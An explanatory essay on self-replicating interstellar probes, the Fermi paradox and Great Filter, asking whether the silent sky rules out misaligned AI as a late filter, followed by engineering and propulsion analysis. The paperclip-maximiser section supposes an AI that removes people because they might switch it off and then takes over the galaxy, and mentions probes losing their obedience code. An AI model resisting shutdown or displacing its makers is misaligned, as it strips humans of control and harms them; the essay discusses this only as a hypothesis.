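# Self-replicating interstellar probes and what the silent sky says about misaligned AI

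## The silent sky, the Great Filter and the single-probe argument

A self-replicating probe is an uncrewed spacecraft that flies to another star, builds working copies of itself from material it finds there, and sends the copies on to more stars. Many writers call it a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out a theory of self-copying machines in the late 1940s. No one on Earth has built one, but astronomers have argued about them for decades because a single probe could become billions with no further effort from whoever launched it, and the galaxy is old enough for somebody to have launched one long ago.

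The argument also bears on artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers fear that a civilisation able to build very capable AI will eventually lose control of it. If that had happened on many worlds, some of the AIs that took over might have sent out probes, and those probes or the things they built should be easy to see by now. Astronomers have seen neither. How much one can infer from this depends on a chain of claims about factories, rockets, copying errors, motives and telescopes, most of which are older than the worry about AI.

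### Fermi's question

The physicist Enrico Fermi asked where the extraterrestrials were over lunch at Los Alamos in the summer of 1950. Jones's *Where Is Everybody?* draws on the recollections of the three colleagues at the table, Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York. The remembered wording varies from the short version in Jones's title to "Don't you ever wonder where everybody is?" in UNLV's *Enrico Fermi alone*.

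The puzzle is usually called the Fermi paradox, but Fermi never made the argument credited to him. Universe Today's *Beyond “Fermi’s Paradox” II* explains that he only asked a question, and that he thought interstellar travel might not be feasible or that travellers might never have found Earth. He died four years after asking it and published nothing on the subject.

No one has yet confirmed a technosignature, which is any sign of technology from beyond Earth, either in the solar system or farther away. This absence is called the silence. A technosignature could be a radio message, waste heat from industry, an artefact in orbit or a mined asteroid.

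### Bracewell's messenger and Hart's Fact A

In 1960 Ronald Bracewell suggested that a civilisation seeking contact with others might do better to send a machine than a radio signal. *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) credits him with the first serious proposal of this kind and summarises his reasoning. Radio is the sensible choice if civilisations lie about ten light-years apart, an automated messenger probe works best at around a hundred, and contact of any sort is close to impossible at a thousand. In Bracewell's scheme, as the website Centauri Dreams describes it, the probe would wait in a planetary system and send back any radio signals it picked up. The inhabitants, puzzled to hear their own broadcasts return, would repeat them. This would confirm that the probe had an audience, and it would begin its message. The drawback was the expense of sending a probe to every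 star the senders wanted to watch.

Fifteen years after Bracewell looked for a way to contact other civilisations, Hart (1975) argued in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* that there are no others in the galaxy. He started from the observation that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now, which he called Fact A. If other civilisations existed, he reasoned, they would eventually have achieved space travel and colonised the galaxy, including Earth, much as humans colonised the Earth.

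Hart knew that this argument was too quick, and he spent most of the paper on rival explanations, which he sorted into four groups. One group holds that interstellar travel is too hard, and Hart replied with estimates of time and fuel. Another holds that others exist but have not had time to arrive. Hart estimated that crossing the galaxy would take under two million years, and the galaxy is about ten billion years old, so this explanation requires a remarkable coincidence: about five thousand such intervals would have had to pass before the first spacefaring species appeared, and humans would then have had to follow within a single one. A third holds that visitors came and left, but this doesn't explain why nobody has come and stayed since.

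Hart called the remaining and largest group of explanations sociological. Other civilisations might prefer contemplation to travel, or destroy themselves in nuclear wars, or have set the Earth aside as a wildlife preserve. Hart objected that any such explanation must hold for every civilisation at all times, since one that works for nine in ten leaves the tenth free to come here. If the inhabitants of a planet of Vega had no interest in space in 600,000 BC, they would also need to have had none a thousand years later, and a thousand years after that. The inhabitants of planets around Procyon, Sirius and Altair would need to have been just as indifferent throughout. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, refers to the mistake of relying on such universal behaviour by a more recent name, the "monocultural fallacy".

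### Tipler's self-copying probe

Hart's colonists were mostly living travellers on voyages that might last for generations. The physicist Frank Tipler replaced them with machines because, as Ornstein (1982) explains in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, machines are less fragile and avoid the cost of keeping travellers alive.

According to Universe Today's *Why Would an Alien Civilization Send Out Von Neumann Probes?*, von Neumann presented the idea of a self-replicating machine in 1948–49, and the book that compiled his notes appeared in 1966, after his death. The central device is a universal constructor, a machine that can build anything, including another universal constructor, if it has the materials and a program of instructions. Others suggested putting such a machine on a starship before Tipler did. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* lists informal speculations by Calder in 1978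 and by Boyce and Davies in 1979, then Freitas's engineering analysis of 1979–80, and criticizes the common mistake of crediting Tipler with the idea. Tipler's contribution was to use these machines to support Hart's argument.

*Els essers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen* (Tipler 1981), the Catalan edition of a paper published in English the year before, describes a probe that carries a universal constructor with roughly human intelligence. The probe also has a means of slowing down at the target star and a smaller engine for moving around once there. On arrival, it uses asteroids, comets and other debris left over from planet formation to build copies of itself and its rocket, which it launches at the nearest stars. It can then explore the system and report home. If its makers wish, it can also build a colony or try to contact any local civilization, as Bracewell had proposed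 for interstellar probes.

Copying removes Bracewell's problem of expense, because the senders pay for only the first few probes, which then build the rest from material in other solar systems. Tipler thought three launches would make total failure very unlikely, at a cost of about three billion dollars, a tenth of the cost of the Apollo programme. Once the probes are on their way, they continue even if the civilisation that launched them dies out.

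He then used the absence of probes to put an upper bound on *p*, the probability that a given star system produces a species capable of interstellar communication within about five billion years. *N* is the number of systems old enough for such a species to have evolved and for its probes to have spread through the galaxy, which Tipler estimated would take under 300 million years. He reasoned that if any of these systems had produced such a species, its probes would be here. None are, so he concluded that *p* is at most about 1/*N*. He took *N* to be roughly the number of stars in the galaxy, some hundred billion. Multiplying the bound on *p* by the number of stars gives at most about one civilisation in the galaxy, which would be ours.

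Kipping's statement of what astronomers now call the Hart-Tipler conjecture helps to separate the claim that nobody in our galaxy has ever launched such a probe from the claim that no other technologically advanced species has ever arisen here. Getting from the first claim to the second requires assuming that an advanced species would launch a probe if it could, and much of the later dispute was about that assumption.

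Carl Sagan and William Newman replied to Tipler in 1983 that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Tipler was still disputing this in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), where he insisted that "they aren't here" is itself a fact from which one can reason. Both sides have a point, because the strength of the evidence depends on how likely one would be to see the thing if it were there. Someone who sees no elephant in the garden has good reason to think there isn't one, but little reason to rule out a flea. Tipler uses self-replicating probes to argue that extraterrestrials, if they existed, would be as hard to miss as the elephant.

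### The Great Filter

If Hart and Tipler are right that nobody has spread across the galaxy, something must have prevented it on a very large number of planets. The economist Robin Hanson used the name "Great Filter" for whatever makes it extremely rare for dead matter to give rise to a civilisation that expands visibly through space.

Many steps lie between a lifeless planet and such a civilisation. The planet has to be suitable. Chemistry has to produce something that copies itself, simple cells have to evolve into complex ones, and complex cells have to evolve into large animals. One of those animals has to develop tools and language, then survive long enough to leave its home planet. The filter could be a single step that almost nothing passes or several that are each merely hard.

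An early filter acts before a species reaches humanity's present stage. For example, the origin of life might be so unlikely that it has happened only once in the visible universe, in which case humans are already past the worst. A late filter acts after the present stage. Planets like ours would then be fairly common, but something would regularly stop their inhabitants before they expand, and the worst would probably still be ahead of us. Hanson therefore thinks that discovering independent life elsewhere would be bad news, because it would show that some of the early steps are easier than they look and so leave more of the filter ahead.

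### Misaligned AI and the paperclip maximiser

Most candidates for a late filter are ways a technological species might destroy itself. The blog post *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* mentions nuclear war, runaway climate change and self-copying nanomachines before turning to AI. A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers did not intend, and it matters here only if it is also capable enough to displace them. The fear, according to the post, is that AI will far surpass humans in every domain and then become the dominant force on the planet, and that almost any goals it happens to have will be bad for the people who built it.

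The standard illustration is the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment associated chiefly with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In it, a very capable AI has the single fixed goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It would have two reasons to get rid of people, even without hating them: they are made of atoms that could become paperclips, and they might try to switch it off. After using up the Earth, it would move on to the other planets and then to other stars, because more metal or energy would always mean more paperclips. The goal is deliberately silly, to show that an AI could be good at planning and engineering and still pursue a goal that no human would think worth having.

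This makes AI an odd kind of filter. A nuclear war can leave nobody on a planet able to build a starship, but a paperclip maximiser that takes over is better at building starships than the previous inhabitants and has a use for the rest of the galaxy. Tipler had considered that a species might refuse to build replicating probes for fear of losing control of them, since a faulty copy could lack the part of the program that kept it obedient. He thought the builders could tie that part so closely to the rest of the program that a machine without it could not reproduce. Failing that, colonies planted by the probes could hunt down any runaway, or the builders might accept it as an intelligent being with a right to its freedom. It makes no difference to an astronomer looking for probes whether anyone still controls them.

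### The argument in six premises

The single-probe argument, applied to AI, runs as follows.

1. A self-replicating probe can be built. Some machine can make working copies of itself, engines included, from the raw material around another star.
2. Such a probe can cross between stars, stop at its destination and still be in working order.
3. Its descendants can fill the galaxy in a time that is short compared with the galaxy's age.
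4. They keep their goal. Over however many generations of copying the journey takes, they go on doing what the first probe did, or at least go on spreading.
5. Among AIs that have displaced their makers, some would launch a probe.
6. We would notice. If the descendants of such a probe had filled the galaxy, humans would have seen them or their works by now.

If many civilisations in our galaxy had ended in misaligned AI early enough for its probes to reach us, we would have seen signs of them. We have seen none, so few civilisations, or none, have ended that way early enough for probes to arrive.

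The conclusion needs the word "many" because the fifth premise claims only that some AIs would launch. *Extraterrestrial Intelligence in the Solar System* summarises Tipler's version similarly, saying that advanced civilisations would develop replicating machines, which "at least one of them would employ" to colonise the galaxy. Let *q* be the chance that any one misaligned AI starts a wave of probes that we would by now have noticed, and let *n* be the number of such AIs there have been. If each case is independent of the others, the chance of a silent sky is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *q* is one in a hundred, then ninety-nine in a hundred of these AIs stay at home, fail on the way or escape our notice. We would then expect silence with a single AI, but with a thousand the chance of silence is about 1 in 23,000. An explanation based on the habits of AIs therefore has to account for all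 of them, since one exception would defeat it, which is Hart's objection to the contemplative Vegans in another form.

The same formula shows that the argument fails if *q* is exactly zero, because the chance of silence is then 1 however large *n* is. Any one of the premises can make *q* zero by failing in every case. If no machine can survive the crossing between stars, the galaxy could contain ten thousand planets ruled by paperclip maximisers, all trying to leave, and the sky would look just as it does now, even if the other five premises were true. The silence would then be no evidence for or against the existence of such planets.

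A premise that fails only in some cases does less damage, because it lowers *q* and a larger *n* can make up the difference. Whether a probe can be built or can cross between stars depends largely on physics, which is the same for everyone, so a fatal difficulty there would stop everyone. Whether an AI wants to launch one may vary from one AI to the next. But if something about how such AIs come to exist gives them all the same inclination, the assumption of independence fails and counting them proves much less. The sixth premise concerns our ability to see what is there. Even Tipler put a question mark in brackets after the word "fact" when he wrote that no alien probes are present in the solar system.

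## How a machine could build a copy of itself from raw material

Von Neumann showed that it is logically possible for a machine to build a working copy of itself, as the first premise of the single-probe argument requires. This does not settle whether anyone could engineer such a machine, and most of the published engineering work consists of designs on paper.

### Von Neumann's scheme

A machine that builds things needs a description of what to build. If the machine is to build a copy of itself, the description apparently has to cover everything inside it, including the description itself. That would require a description of the description, then a description of that one, and so on, in an endless series that no finite machine could hold.

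Von Neumann's way out was to leave the description out of what it describes. His machine has three working parts and a stored description, which most accounts picture as a tape. A constructor builds whatever a tape specifies. A copier duplicates a tape without acting on it. A controller switches these two on and off in the right order. The tape specifies the constructor, the copier and the controller, but not the tape itself. Replication then goes like this:

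1. The controller feeds the tape to the constructor, which follows it as a set of instructions and builds a new constructor, copier and controller.
2. The controller feeds the same tape to the copier, which duplicates it mark by mark, much as a typist can copy a page in a language she doesn't know.
3. The controller puts the duplicate tape into the new machine and switches the machine on.

*D* stands for the three working parts and φ(*D*) for the tape that describes them. The process starts with one *D* + φ(*D*) and ends with two, without ever needing a description of φ(*D*). It counts as replication because the machine copies the tape as well as building the parts. As Hein and Baxter point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018), a machine that only builds from an instruction has not replicated itself, because it has not passed on the instruction. Its offspring would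 have all the working parts but be unable to build anything.

Von Neumann worked the idea out for an imaginary machine on a flat sheet of square cells. In the simplest example that Freitas describes, the machine is a box of 80 by 400 cells, made from three kinds of part, with a tail of coded instructions 150,000 cells long. The instructions take up nearly five times as much room as the box. Living cells use DNA in the same two ways that the machine uses its instructions, reading it to make proteins and copying it when they divide. Biologists worked out the details only after von Neumann had described his scheme.

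A machine could also copy itself without a stored description by inspecting its own parts. Freitas summarises a design by Richard Laing in which a machine builds an analyser that examines the original machine part by part, and the constructor builds a duplicate from the findings.

Von Neumann's physical version of the machine works in a stockroom that already holds every component it needs. Freitas thought this was fair, since people also need a supply of air, water, proteins and vitamins to reproduce. A probe at another star would have rock, ice, gas and starlight instead of finished components. Freitas accepted that a probe could not get ready-made parts from its surroundings, and so would have to carry far more information than any replicating machine built by then.

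### Closure

Closure is the share of its own parts, materials, energy and information that a replicator can produce without outside supply. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, Ellery (2025) calls for closure of matter, energy and information together, because making each component involves mining, refining, shaping and assembly, all of which take power and data. A factory might be able to wind a motor but have no metal for the wire. Or it might have the wire and the winding machine but need more electricity than any generator it can build will supply.

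Engineers often state closure as a percentage of mass, which can make a design look closer to copying itself than it is, because the parts that are hardest to make tend to be light. A computer chip weighs a few grams, but making one takes extremely pure silicon and machines that can draw features far finer than a hair, and those machines are themselves full of chips. Adding equipment to make the last few per cent of the parts therefore adds new parts that the probe must also make. Borgue and Hein (2020) met this problem in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* when they looked for a 3D printer that could make electronics and solar cells in space. The available printers were complicated and weighed over 100 kilograms. A probe that carried one would also have to be able to copy it, which would take more raw material and still more precise machinery.

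A factory on the Moon could get around this by importing its chips, but the total number of probes in an interstellar lineage could never exceed the number of sets of chips aboard the first probe. If each copy needed one gram of parts from home, the first probe would have to set out with 100,000 tonnes of them for its lineage to reach a hundred billion stars. A probe with 99 per cent closure therefore supports the single-probe argument only if something at the destination can eventually supply the missing one per cent.

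### From a lunar factory to a starship

In the summer of 1980, NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education sponsored a ten-week study at the University of Santa Clara that produced a plan for a self-replicating factory on the Moon. The plan appeared in the study's proceedings as *Replicating Systems Concepts* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982). The factory would start from a seed of 100 tons. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, one reason for that figure was that NASA could plausibly hope to land about that much, roughly the mass of four Apollo lunar modules. The figure therefore partly reflected what rockets could carry, and a factory able to copy itself might need a heavier seed.

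Replication was attractive because it allowed production to grow quickly. In an example from NASA's Telefactors Working Group, also reported in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 100-ton payload on the Moon has to make a million tons of solar cells, enough for 500 gigawatts. A factory that could not replicate would need 6,000 years, which works out to about 170 tons a year. If, for illustration, every factory could build one copy of itself each year, there would be 1,024 factories after ten years, and together they could finish the job in about six more.

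The planners also had a way to avoid one kind of closure, since much of the information the factory needed could come from outside. Its computer might only manage machines that people on Earth operated by remote control, or it might run routine operations under human supervision. This is practical on the Moon, which radio signals reach in a little over a second. They take more than four years to reach the nearest star, so an interstellar probe would have to operate on its own.

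Freitas's design for such a probe, REPRO, is an enlarged version of Daedalus, a fusion-powered starship that the British Interplanetary Society had designed to fly past Barnard's star. REPRO has to stop when it arrives, and its engines and fuel bring its total mass to 10.7 million tonnes. The payload is about a thousand tonnes, including a seed of about 443 tonnes that lands on a moon of a giant planet and spends 500 years building a factory. The factory then builds one new REPRO every 500 years, so the first copy leaves about a thousand years after the parent arrives.

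About 94 per cent of REPRO's mass is fusion fuel, helium-3 and deuterium from the giant planet's atmosphere. A factory that could only collect fuel would therefore already have 94 per cent closure by mass. The rest of the ship weighs about 560,000 tonnes, well over a thousand times as much as the seed.

To work out which elements a copy would need, Freitas started with the alloys that the Daedalus designers had specified, which left about 55 per cent of the non-fuel mass unaccounted for. He filled the gap with statistics on annual US consumption from 1972 to 1976, treating the country as one factory and leaving out materials a starship doesn't need, such as the carbon black in tyres. The resulting inventory lists the elements to mine and their rough quantities, but it doesn't show that 443 tonnes of machinery could turn them into a fusion engine. Freitas presented REPRO as a demonstration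 of plausibility and wrote that its "ultimate feasibility remains unknown".

Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, argues that a self-replicating system based on present technology would have to be a collection of machines. This has little in common with the popular picture of a single robot that splits in two. Robots would gather resources, a "slow assembler" would refine these into components for a large factory, and the factory would make more robots and assemblers. Only the robots and the assembler would need to travel.

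### A probe with two-thirds of its parts made in space

Borgue and Hein asked how much of itself a small probe could copy with technology that exists now or soon will. Their probe weighs under 100 kilograms and mines asteroids within the solar system. Its robotic arm scoops up material, and a five-kilogram printer shapes a "metal clay", made of metal powder from one kind of asteroid and an organic binder from another. Heating the clay burns off the binder and fuses the metal. The arm then assembles the parts.

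The probe can make 47 kilograms of each copy this way, which Borgue and Hein round to 70 per cent of the copy's mass. This includes structures, antennas and the mechanical parts of the mining gear, thrusters and printer. The computers, sensors, radios, solar cells, wiring and optics make up the other 23 kilograms and have to come from Earth. The parent carries a supply of these parts, and replication stops when the supply runs out.

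Even as a way to save on launches, self-replication breaks even only after about 17 replications, by Borgue and Hein's estimate. An ordinary probe with the same instruments would weigh about 25 kilograms, since it needs no mine or workshop, so each copy made in space saves very little. Raising closure to 75 per cent would lower the break-even point to seven replications, but raising it to 90 per cent would lower it only to four. The parts still sent from Earth at that point are mostly electronics, which cost little to launch and are very hard to make.

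The need for energy confines the design to the solar system. Sunlight delivers about 1,374 watts per square metre near the Earth and about 50 near Jupiter, and a probe between the stars would get almost none. Nuclear power would solve this, but it needs uranium and thorium, which make up well under one part per million of asteroid material. Borgue and Hein concluded that a fully self-replicating probe was not feasible with current technology, although they thought someone could build their partially self-replicating one within ten years.

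They also judged in 2020 that no AI could run a large automated mining and manufacturing operation, and kept the probe small partly so that people on Earth could supervise it. Barlow expected that running such an operation would take great skill within narrow limits, but not human-level initiative or judgement. This obstacle matters less here than the others, because an AI able to displace its makers should also be able to run a mine, though it would still need a way to make chips.

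### Ellery's low-technology factory

Alex Ellery, a space engineer at Carleton University in Canada, wants to redesign the replicator to use the simplest technology that will do the job. He would make it from common minerals and reuse the same few mechanisms throughout. Porcelain, for example, can insulate electrical junctions if plastic is scarce. Once a simple universal constructor is working, it can build more complicated machines.

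Ellery's plan for a factory on the Moon shows how materials can be reused in a closed loop. Hydrochloric acid breaks down anorthite, a common mineral of the lunar highlands, into silica and the chlorides of aluminium and calcium. Gentle heating of the aluminium chloride recovers three-quarters of the acid and leaves aluminium hydroxide, which stronger heating turns into alumina, from which aluminium metal is made. Chlorine is scarce on the Moon, so the process would soon stop if it used up its acid. The calcium chloride is melted and used as the electrolyte in which an electric current strips oxygen from metal oxides. Ellery thinks such a factory could achieve full closure by adding metals from asteroids.

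Ellery assumes that each fully grown 20-tonne factory module would need two megawatts of electricity, as much as a solar array 100 metres on each side would supply in full sunlight. Because lunar nights last two weeks, he prefers nuclear reactors to solar power, fuelled with uranium bred from lunar thorium. Thorium is more plentiful on the Moon than in asteroids, so his design can use an energy source that Borgue and Hein had to give up.

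Ellery's *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022) also shortens Freitas's list of machinery. A 3D printer can do much of the fabrication and assembly, and making parts only when needed removes the need for a warehouse. For electronics, Ellery proposes printing neural-network circuits from much the same materials as his motors. This is the boldest part of the plan, because it would eliminate conventional chips, but also the least proven, because Borgue and Hein, like most others who have studied the problem, expect a practical replicator to need considerable computing power. Simple circuits are easier to copy, but no one has yet shown that a factory can make enough of them to run itself.

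Ellery takes all this as support for Tipler's conclusion. He argues that if humans are about to acquire self-replicating machines, any other technological species should have acquired them too. His argument depends on how close humans are to having such machines.

### What engineers have built

Machines that copy themselves from ready-made parts have existed for decades. Freitas cited simple devices by Lionel Penrose and others that reproduced in specially prepared surroundings, and Borgue and Hein list later robots that assemble duplicates from prefabricated modules. These machines rely on a supply of finished parts, as in von Neumann's stockroom. They don't mine or refine material or make their own parts, which are the steps that make closure difficult.

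Several teams have demonstrated single steps of the process. The Japanese spacecraft Hayabusa2 and NASA's OSIRIS-REx have collected material from asteroids. A printer has been making plastic parts aboard the International Space Station since 2016, and the company Planetary Resources printed an object from powdered meteorite metal. Ellery's group has 3D-printed electric motors using the kinds of material it expects to find in other star systems. In his 2022 paper, Ellery claims only to have identified a way to print the neural-network circuits. According to *Cosmic Clue*, a newsletter post about his work, the group has also extracted aluminium from imitation lunar soil and printed it into working hardware.

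These are real advances on 1980, when Freitas had to rely on scaling rules and national statistics. But none of them is a machine that can turn rock into a copy of itself, and joining the steps may be harder than any one of them. The motor still needs a controller, and the printer still needs another printer to replace it. In 2025 Ellery still described self-replication as a near-term capability. His forecast that it is "imminent" rests on a few demonstrated components and a detailed plan for the rest.

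### How small an industry can be

The only industrial system known to make all its own machines is the entire economy of the Earth. Chip plants depend on makers of lenses, pumps and pure chemicals, who depend on other suppliers, and the chain runs through most of the world's industry and millions of skilled people. Nobody knows how small such a system could be and still make everything it needs. A sceptic can accept von Neumann's proof and still suspect that the smallest self-sustaining industry is too big to put on a starship.

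By Freitas's figures, REPRO needs over ten thousand tonnes of ship for every tonne of payload, because it has to carry fuel for stopping as well as for starting. At that ratio, a million-tonne seed would need a ship of more than ten billion tonnes, and the factory at the destination would have to be large enough to build another one.

However, the seed could be small and build the rest of the industry in stages, as Barlow's slow assembler and Ellery's simple constructor would. It could bring its own chips and run on them until the factory could make more. On Freitas's timetable, those chips might have to last up to 500 years, which would be very hard, though spare parts could help.

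Every living cell is a compact replicator. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, compares a probe to a cell as part of an argument about copying errors. The cell's DNA is the blueprint, and its ribosomes, the molecular machines that make proteins, act as the universal constructor. Ribosomes are partly protein, so they also make parts for new ribosomes. A typical bacterium weighs about a millionth of a millionth of a gram, and some bacteria need only light, water, air and dissolved minerals. Cells therefore show that no law of physics requires a replicator to be the size of an economy. Ellery mentions a proposal by the geneticist George Church to send living probes of about that bacterial mass to worlds with liquid water, where they would multiply and build glowing arrays to signal home, but he considers larger machines more feasible for humans.

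Kowald also points to a difference that weakens the analogy. A ribosome can make all of a cell's proteins, whereas a probe's many unlike parts have to be made separately and then assembled. Cells can be small because one process makes nearly all their machinery from the same few building blocks. Fusion engines, magnets and solar cells share no such process, and no known organism builds anything like them. Designers might reduce this difference by using fewer materials and processes, as Ellery is trying to do, or by building machines molecule by molecule, as cells do. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* notes that Freitas left the second option out of his 1980 analysis. The cell makes a small replicator believable, but it is much weaker evidence for a small replicator that can also build a starship.

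## Crossing interstellar space: speed, energy and stopping

A probe has to carry its factory, however small, to another star and stop there. The nearest star, Proxima Centauri, is 4.24 light-years away. A probe moving at a tenth of the speed of light, written 0.1*c*, would arrive in about 42 years. Relativity rules out reaching *c*, but energy, fuel and dust limit most designs to speeds well below it.

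Relativity also sets the minimum energy needed to bring a probe to a given speed. Each kilogram moving at speed *v* has (γ − 1)*c*² joules of kinetic energy, where γ, the Lorentz factor, is 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²). At 0.1*c* this is 4.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> joules, which a one-gigawatt power station produces in about five days. At 0.5*c* it is 1.4 × 10<sup>16</sup> joules, more than five months of the station's output. Any real launch system would need more, because it would waste some energy.

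### Rockets that have to stop

A rocket moves by throwing propellant backwards, and it has to accelerate all the propellant it hasn't yet used. At speeds well below that of light, the rocket equation is

Δ*v* = *v*<sub>e</sub> ln(*m*<sub>0</sub>/*m*<sub>1</sub>)

where Δ*v* is the total change in speed, *v*<sub>e</sub> is the speed of the exhaust, *m*<sub>0</sub> is the mass at the start and *m*<sub>1</sub> is the mass left at the end. Each further change in speed equal to *v*<sub>e</sub> multiplies the starting mass by about 2.7. Stopping costs as much Δ*v* as starting, so a rocket that has to do both needs the square of the mass ratio.

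*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) uses the relativistic form of this equation and gives a fusion rocket an exhaust speed of 0.0843*c*. It takes 500 tonnes as the upper limit for a replicator, a little more than the mass of Freitas's seed. If the rocket carries that payload at 0.1*c*, braking requires a mass ratio of 3.29, so the rocket must weigh about 1,640 tonnes when it begins to slow down. Getting that mass up to speed requires the same ratio again, so the rocket leaves home weighing 5,400 tonnes, nearly eleven times its payload. At 0.5*c* each ratio is 676, and the rocket would weigh about 230 million tonnes at launch.

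This exhaust speed is close to ideal, because the calculation assumes that fuel makes up 95 per cent of the rocket, that all the fusion energy goes into the exhaust, and that the rocket gradually feeds its own machinery into the exhaust as extra propellant. The calculation also uses deuterium and tritium, which would not work on a long trip because half the tritium decays about every twelve years. This is easy to fix, since deuterium and helium-3 release about as much energy. A less efficient engine would be a bigger problem. Halving the exhaust speed squares the mass ratio and raises the mass of the 0.1*c* rocket from 5,400 tonnes to about 58,000. REPRO, a more detailed design, weighs over ten thousand times its payload.

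### Launchers that stay at home

A probe need not carry fuel to accelerate if a laser at home pushes it by a light sail, which is a thin mirror. Williams (2026), in *Interstellar Travel IV*, counts laser-driven sails among the most plausible ways to reach another star within a human lifetime.

The push is weak, however. The force on a perfect mirror is twice the beam's power divided by *c*, so a 100-gigawatt beam exerts about 670 newtons, roughly the weight of an adult. That can bring a few grams to 0.2*c* in ten minutes. Bringing 500 tonnes to 0.1*c* would take more than 700 years, even if the sail weighed nothing, and the beam would have to stay focused on it for 36 light-years. The push also weakens as the sail speeds up, because light reaches a receding mirror with a longer wavelength and therefore less energy. Two physicists at the Harbin Institute of Technology worked out this effect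 in a preprint, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Interstellar lightsails resist acceleration above 75% of light speed*. Sails therefore suit a seed-sized replicator much better than a factory-sized one.

A coilgun uses a long row of electromagnets, each of which pulls the probe forward and switches off as the probe passes. Armstrong and Sandberg note that superconductors could in theory make it almost 100 per cent efficient, but they assume 50 per cent. But even if the probe can withstand 40,000 times Earth's gravity, the barrel would have to be 1.2 million kilometres long to bring it to 0.1*c*, about three times the distance to the Moon. To reach 0.8*c*, the barrel would have to stretch from the Earth to the Sun.

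Braking is harder with either launcher, because the probe reaches its target at full speed and the machine that accelerated it is light-years away. Benford (2026), in *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)*, mentions two ways to slow a sail at Mars: a second laser at the destination, or a separate mirror, proposed by Robert Forward, that reflects the beam from home back against the sail. The first probe to reach a star would have no laser there to slow it, and Forward's method would need a beam that stayed narrow over several light-years. A magnetic sail would need neither a laser nor propellant, because its field would drag against the surrounding magnetic fields and thin charged gas. Armstrong and Sandberg mention it as an option but do not rely on it.

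Their probes brake with rockets instead, so the launcher has to accelerate the braking fuel as well as the replicator. To deliver 500 tonnes at 0.5*c*, it would launch about 340,000 tonnes. That is still far less than the 230 million tonnes a rocket would start with if it also did the accelerating.

### Dust and gas

Space between the stars contains thin gas and a few grains of dust, and a fast probe runs into both. At 0.1*c* a hydrogen atom strikes with about 4.7 million electronvolts, much like a particle from a radioactive source, so the gas steadily irradiates the front of the probe. A grain of dust explodes on impact.

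Armstrong and Sandberg assume a probe that can survive an impact of 800 kilojoules, which they compare to a grenade, and can repair itself after anything smaller. At 0.99*c*, a grain of about 1.5 billionths of a gram would exceed that limit. At 0.1*c*, the grain would have to be about 1,200 times heavier, or roughly a tenth of a millimetre across. Larger grains are rarer, and under the size distribution that Armstrong and Sandberg use, the slower probe would meet a few hundred times fewer grains able to destroy it.

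Designers have suggested several ways to protect a probe from dust. A light, disposable shield could fly ahead and turn grains into charged particles, which a magnetic field on the probe would deflect. Benford describes a thin sail that turns edge-on after launch, making it a much smaller target.

The sender can also launch spares. If a probe has cross-section *A* and travels a distance *d* through space containing ρ dangerous grains per unit of volume, its chance of getting through is e<sup>−*dA*ρ</sup>. If that chance is one half, the chance of losing all ten probes sent to the same star is about one in a thousand. Spares help against accidents that strike probes independently, such as dust impacts, but not against a design fault, which could destroy all ten.

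Armstrong and Sandberg give figures only for the space between galaxies, and they acknowledge that dust is much denser inside a galaxy. But a ten-light-year hop is about a billion times shorter than their longest journeys, and a probe can stop at each star to make replacements.

### Armstrong and Sandberg's "six hours"

*Eternity in six hours* is about sending probes to other galaxies, but most of its calculation applies to any launch. Armstrong and Sandberg start with a replicator of 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. They base this mass on an analogy with living things, noting that the smallest acorns weigh a gram and can build a tree that makes more acorns. The replicator, unlike a tree, has to build a fission engine, so the estimate relies on the same uncertain step from cells to starships as before. They repeat the calculation with a 500-tonne replicator in case the small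 one is impossible.

A fixed launcher fires each probe, and a rocket on board stops it. Armstrong and Sandberg consider three kinds of rocket and the speed from which each can reasonably brake. The launch times are for senders who devote the whole output of a collector around the Sun to the project.

| Braking rocket | Launch speed | Launch mass with a 30 g replicator | Probes per galaxy | Launch time, 30 g replicator | Launch time, 500 t replicator |
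|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 0.5*c* | 35 tonnes | 2 | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 0.8*c* | 15 tonnes | 2 | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 0.99*c* | 5 kg | 40 | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

Another possible design is a one-kilogram probe with no braking rocket, for galaxies so distant that the expansion of the universe would take away most of its speed.

The collector is a swarm of mirrors orbiting the Sun, made by taking Mercury apart. Mining starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. A tenth of the available energy launches material into space, and the rest is used for processing or lost. The material takes five years to become new collectors in orbit, which beam power back to Mercury and speed up the mining. Because the growth is exponential, dismantling the whole planet takes about 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last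 four. If half of Mercury's mass becomes mirrors, they can surround the Sun with a layer equivalent to half a millimetre of iron.

The six-hour figure comes from the fusion case. At 0.8*c*, probes could reach about 762 million galaxies, and sending two to each would take 1.52 billion probes. Each carries about 9 × 10<sup>20</sup> joules of kinetic energy, for a total of 1.37 × 10<sup>30</sup> joules. The Sun produces 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, the collector captures a third of that, and the launcher passes on half of what the collector supplies. Dividing the total energy by the remaining 6.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> watts gives about 21,600 seconds, or six hours. This figure excludes the 31 years of construction and the billions of years some probes would spend in flight.

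The Sun's output, the mass of Mercury, the kinetic energy of the probes and the energy released by each nuclear reaction are established physics. The density of dust between galaxies is estimated from observations. Almost everything else depends on future engineering: the replicator, the nearly lossless rockets, the supply of antimatter, the launcher, the unsupervised dismantling of a planet, and machinery that still works after crossing between galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg justify these inputs with two general assumptions, that humans can eventually do anything nature does and that machines can do any task people can. They add that most steps have alternatives, so the plan could still work if one design failed.

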